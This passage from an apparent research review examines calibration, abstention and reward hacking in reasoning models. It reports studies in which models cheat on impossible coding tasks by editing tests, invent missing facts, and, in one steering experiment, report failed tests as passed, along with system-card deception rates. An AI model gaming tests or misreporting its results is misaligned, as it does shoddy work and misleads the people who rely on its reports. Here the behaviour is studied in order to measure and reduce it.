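|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, AIME | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| ECE, AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| AUROC, AIME | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| ECE, GPQA | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| ECE, SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Questions not attempted, SimpleQA and FreshQA | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |

On AIME, imitation and reinforcement learning seem to have improved calibration in different ways. A model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. By this estimate, average confidence was about 85% for the instruction-tuned model and 90% for the one that imitated R1. Imitation therefore reduced calibration error by raising accuracy, without making the model less confident. The Skywork model's average confidence was at most 70%, lower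 than that of the model it started from. It also ranked its answers better.

Skywork is also one of the few models whose developers described their filter, which drops always-solved and never-solved prompts before training. The model tested here was an earlier preview, whose filter may have differed. If it was similar, calibration improved despite two-sided filtering, though it might have improved more without it. DeepCoder-14B, which other developers trained on code with reinforcement learning, also had a lower ECE than its starting model on all six question sets, though some of the differences were small.

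These results disagree with the controlled runs of Ma and colleagues, in which GRPO made the model's stated confidence worse at ranking answers. The models, training data and prompts all differed, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence about GRPO because they trained and tested one model themselves, but Zeng and colleagues show that a decline is not inevitable.

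In an apparent contradiction, the same study also found that the reasoning models almost stopped declining to answer factual questions. Imitation caused nearly all of this drop, from 2,492 unattempted questions to 76, and reinforcement learning changed the number little. At 14 billion parameters, imitation reduced the number from 1,136 to 102, and it was 103 after reinforcement learning.

A model can become better calibrated while abstaining less, because calibration and abstention are different behaviours. A model that answers 100 hard questions with 40% confidence in each answer and gets 40 right has an ECE of zero, yet it never abstains. On the factual questions, Zeng and colleagues calculated calibration only over attempted answers, so declined questions could not affect the score. Their mathematics and science questions all had answers, whereas *AbstentionBench* scored models on unanswerable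 questions. A model can learn to estimate its chance of solving competition problems without learning to check for missing facts.

### Answering after noticing what is missing

When Kirichenko and colleagues gave the judge the models' reasoning as well as their final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, although the models still ended with a definite answer. This suggests that reasoning models have not entirely lost the ability to recognise unanswerable questions. The test has a weakness, because reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" on answerable questions too, so counting doubts in the reasoning also produced more false abstentions.

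*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 1,000 unanswerable problems from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, the dataset that Song, Shi and Zhao built for *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. In the main comparison, abstention ranged from 17% for a DeepSeek model based on Llama 8B to 54% for Qwen3-14B. In some of the responses that did not abstain, the model invented the missing fact. In others, it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, sometimes after writing that the problem could not be solved.

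The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had gone in circles, the model abstained at least once. When asked, it could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, but that request was leading because it told the model that the question was unanswerable. The repeated interruptions also gave the model several chances to succeed.

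Internal activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on such a request. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable problems, and most probes were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. The probes may have partly detected traces of the artificial editing. But a method that monitored these signals and encouraged abstention during reasoning raised the Llama-based model's abstention rate from 17% to 61% without changing its weights. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one point.

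These findings agree with Li and Gu's results from Qwen3's probes and written reasoning, and suggest that reasoning training mostly changes how a model responds to its uncertainty. Further training can restore some abstention, as Li and Gu showed with a single example and as *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports for a reward that favours efficient reasoning.

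### Coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly

A programming task whose tests contradict its description is similar to an unanswerable question. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such tasks by editing the tests in two established benchmarks. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the instructions, for instance by changing the tests.

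GPT-5 passed 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests drawn from real software projects. The rate depended heavily on the instructions. On shorter programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests. Without that request, GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier model o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. When the prompt told the models to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

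Zhong and colleagues also let models end a task by flagging it for a person. On the software projects, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Many failures to report an impossible task may therefore occur because the model can only keep submitting code or cheat.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time without a warning against cheating and 20.0% with one. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% and 37.5% of the time, respectively.

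*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on seven tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. In the 46 valid runs without added social pressure or false permission, no model edited the protected tests. Under strict instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 reported the problem to a person in all 13 of these runs, but with the benchmark's original wording it did so in none of seven.

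This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models have stopped cheating. Zhang counted only edits to the protected tests, whereas *ImpossibleBench* counts any pass. The prompts also listed reporting and stopping as permitted actions. Seven runs without an edit are compatible with a true edit rate of up to about a third.

### Expecting a solution or being rewarded for a pass

One hypothesis is that training only on solvable tasks teaches a model to expect a solution. If a trainer drops every task that the model never solves, each remaining task has at least one passing answer. The model might then assume that every task can be passed, and so keep searching when it should stop or try something improper. Another hypothesis is that the model tries to pass the tests because training rewards passing them, whether or not it expects a solution.

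The rival explanation fits the evidence better. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Bad* that Qwen3.6-27B recognised the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench* and often cheated anyway. To study what preceded the cheating, they had the model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no cheating in them. They used the average difference between its activations on the two kinds of story to measure how badly a task was going. This measure rose over the ten turns before the model first edited a test.

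The team then adjusted the activations along this direction. On a task where the model normally cheated 97% of the time, a moderate reduction lowered the rate to 39%. The model kept submitting honest fixes for longer even though it still recognised that the tests could not be satisfied, so a mistaken belief that a solution exists can't be the main cause of the change. A larger reduction stopped the cheating altogether, but the model then often reported failed tests as passed. The steering results come from two tasks, and the measure had a different relationship to cheating in GPT-OSS-20B.

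Rewarding models for passing checks improperly is also enough to make them do it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose checks it could exploit. The model's cheating rate on impossible versions of short programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned principles against gaming evaluations also learned to cheat. The experiment used deliberately exploitable tasks, so it can't show how much ordinary training contributes.

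The first hypothesis is also doubtful as an account of filtering. As with unanswerable questions, keeping tasks the model never passes in the GRPO training set would not teach it that some tasks have no solution, unless it were rewarded for reporting the problem.

A difficulty filter also doesn't reliably keep impossible tasks out of training. Once a model can sometimes pass an impossible task by cheating, dynamic sampling keeps that task, as it keeps other tasks with exploitable checks. The reference-solution check that Cheng and colleagues used for code would remove such a task earlier.

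### Rewarding models for admitting that a task is infeasible

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave its reasoning model tasks that were partly or wholly infeasible and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were too large, some web-research tools returned errors, and some requests referred to a missing image. The card compares the resulting model with o3.

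| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception in coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deception with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deception about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Abstention recall, *AbstentionBench* | 44% | 53% |

The improvements were largest on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. Recall on *AbstentionBench*, which covers a much wider range of questions, rose by only nine points. The comparison does not show how much of any improvement came from the infeasible tasks, because GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways and OpenAI did not publish a version trained without them.

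Training a model to admit that it is stuck may not be enough to stop it from cheating when it still can. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks with contradictory tests, compared with 49% for o3, even though GPT-5 had learned to admit failure on coding tasks. A model can get a pass by changing a test if the test is editable, but it may have no way to get one when a network connection is missing.

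The card's results on SimpleQA show that a reasoning model can learn to abstain much more often. The smaller model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 52% unanswered. The earlier o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and left only about 1% unanswered. Accuracy was nearly the same, but the newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers. The larger GPT-5 reasoning model changed less, leaving about 5% unanswered compared with almost none for o3. OpenAI does not say which part of training caused the difference.

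The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning only in general terms and doesn't mention a prompt filter. Developers also seldom report calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how training on human feedback affected calibration, but reports on later releases did not.
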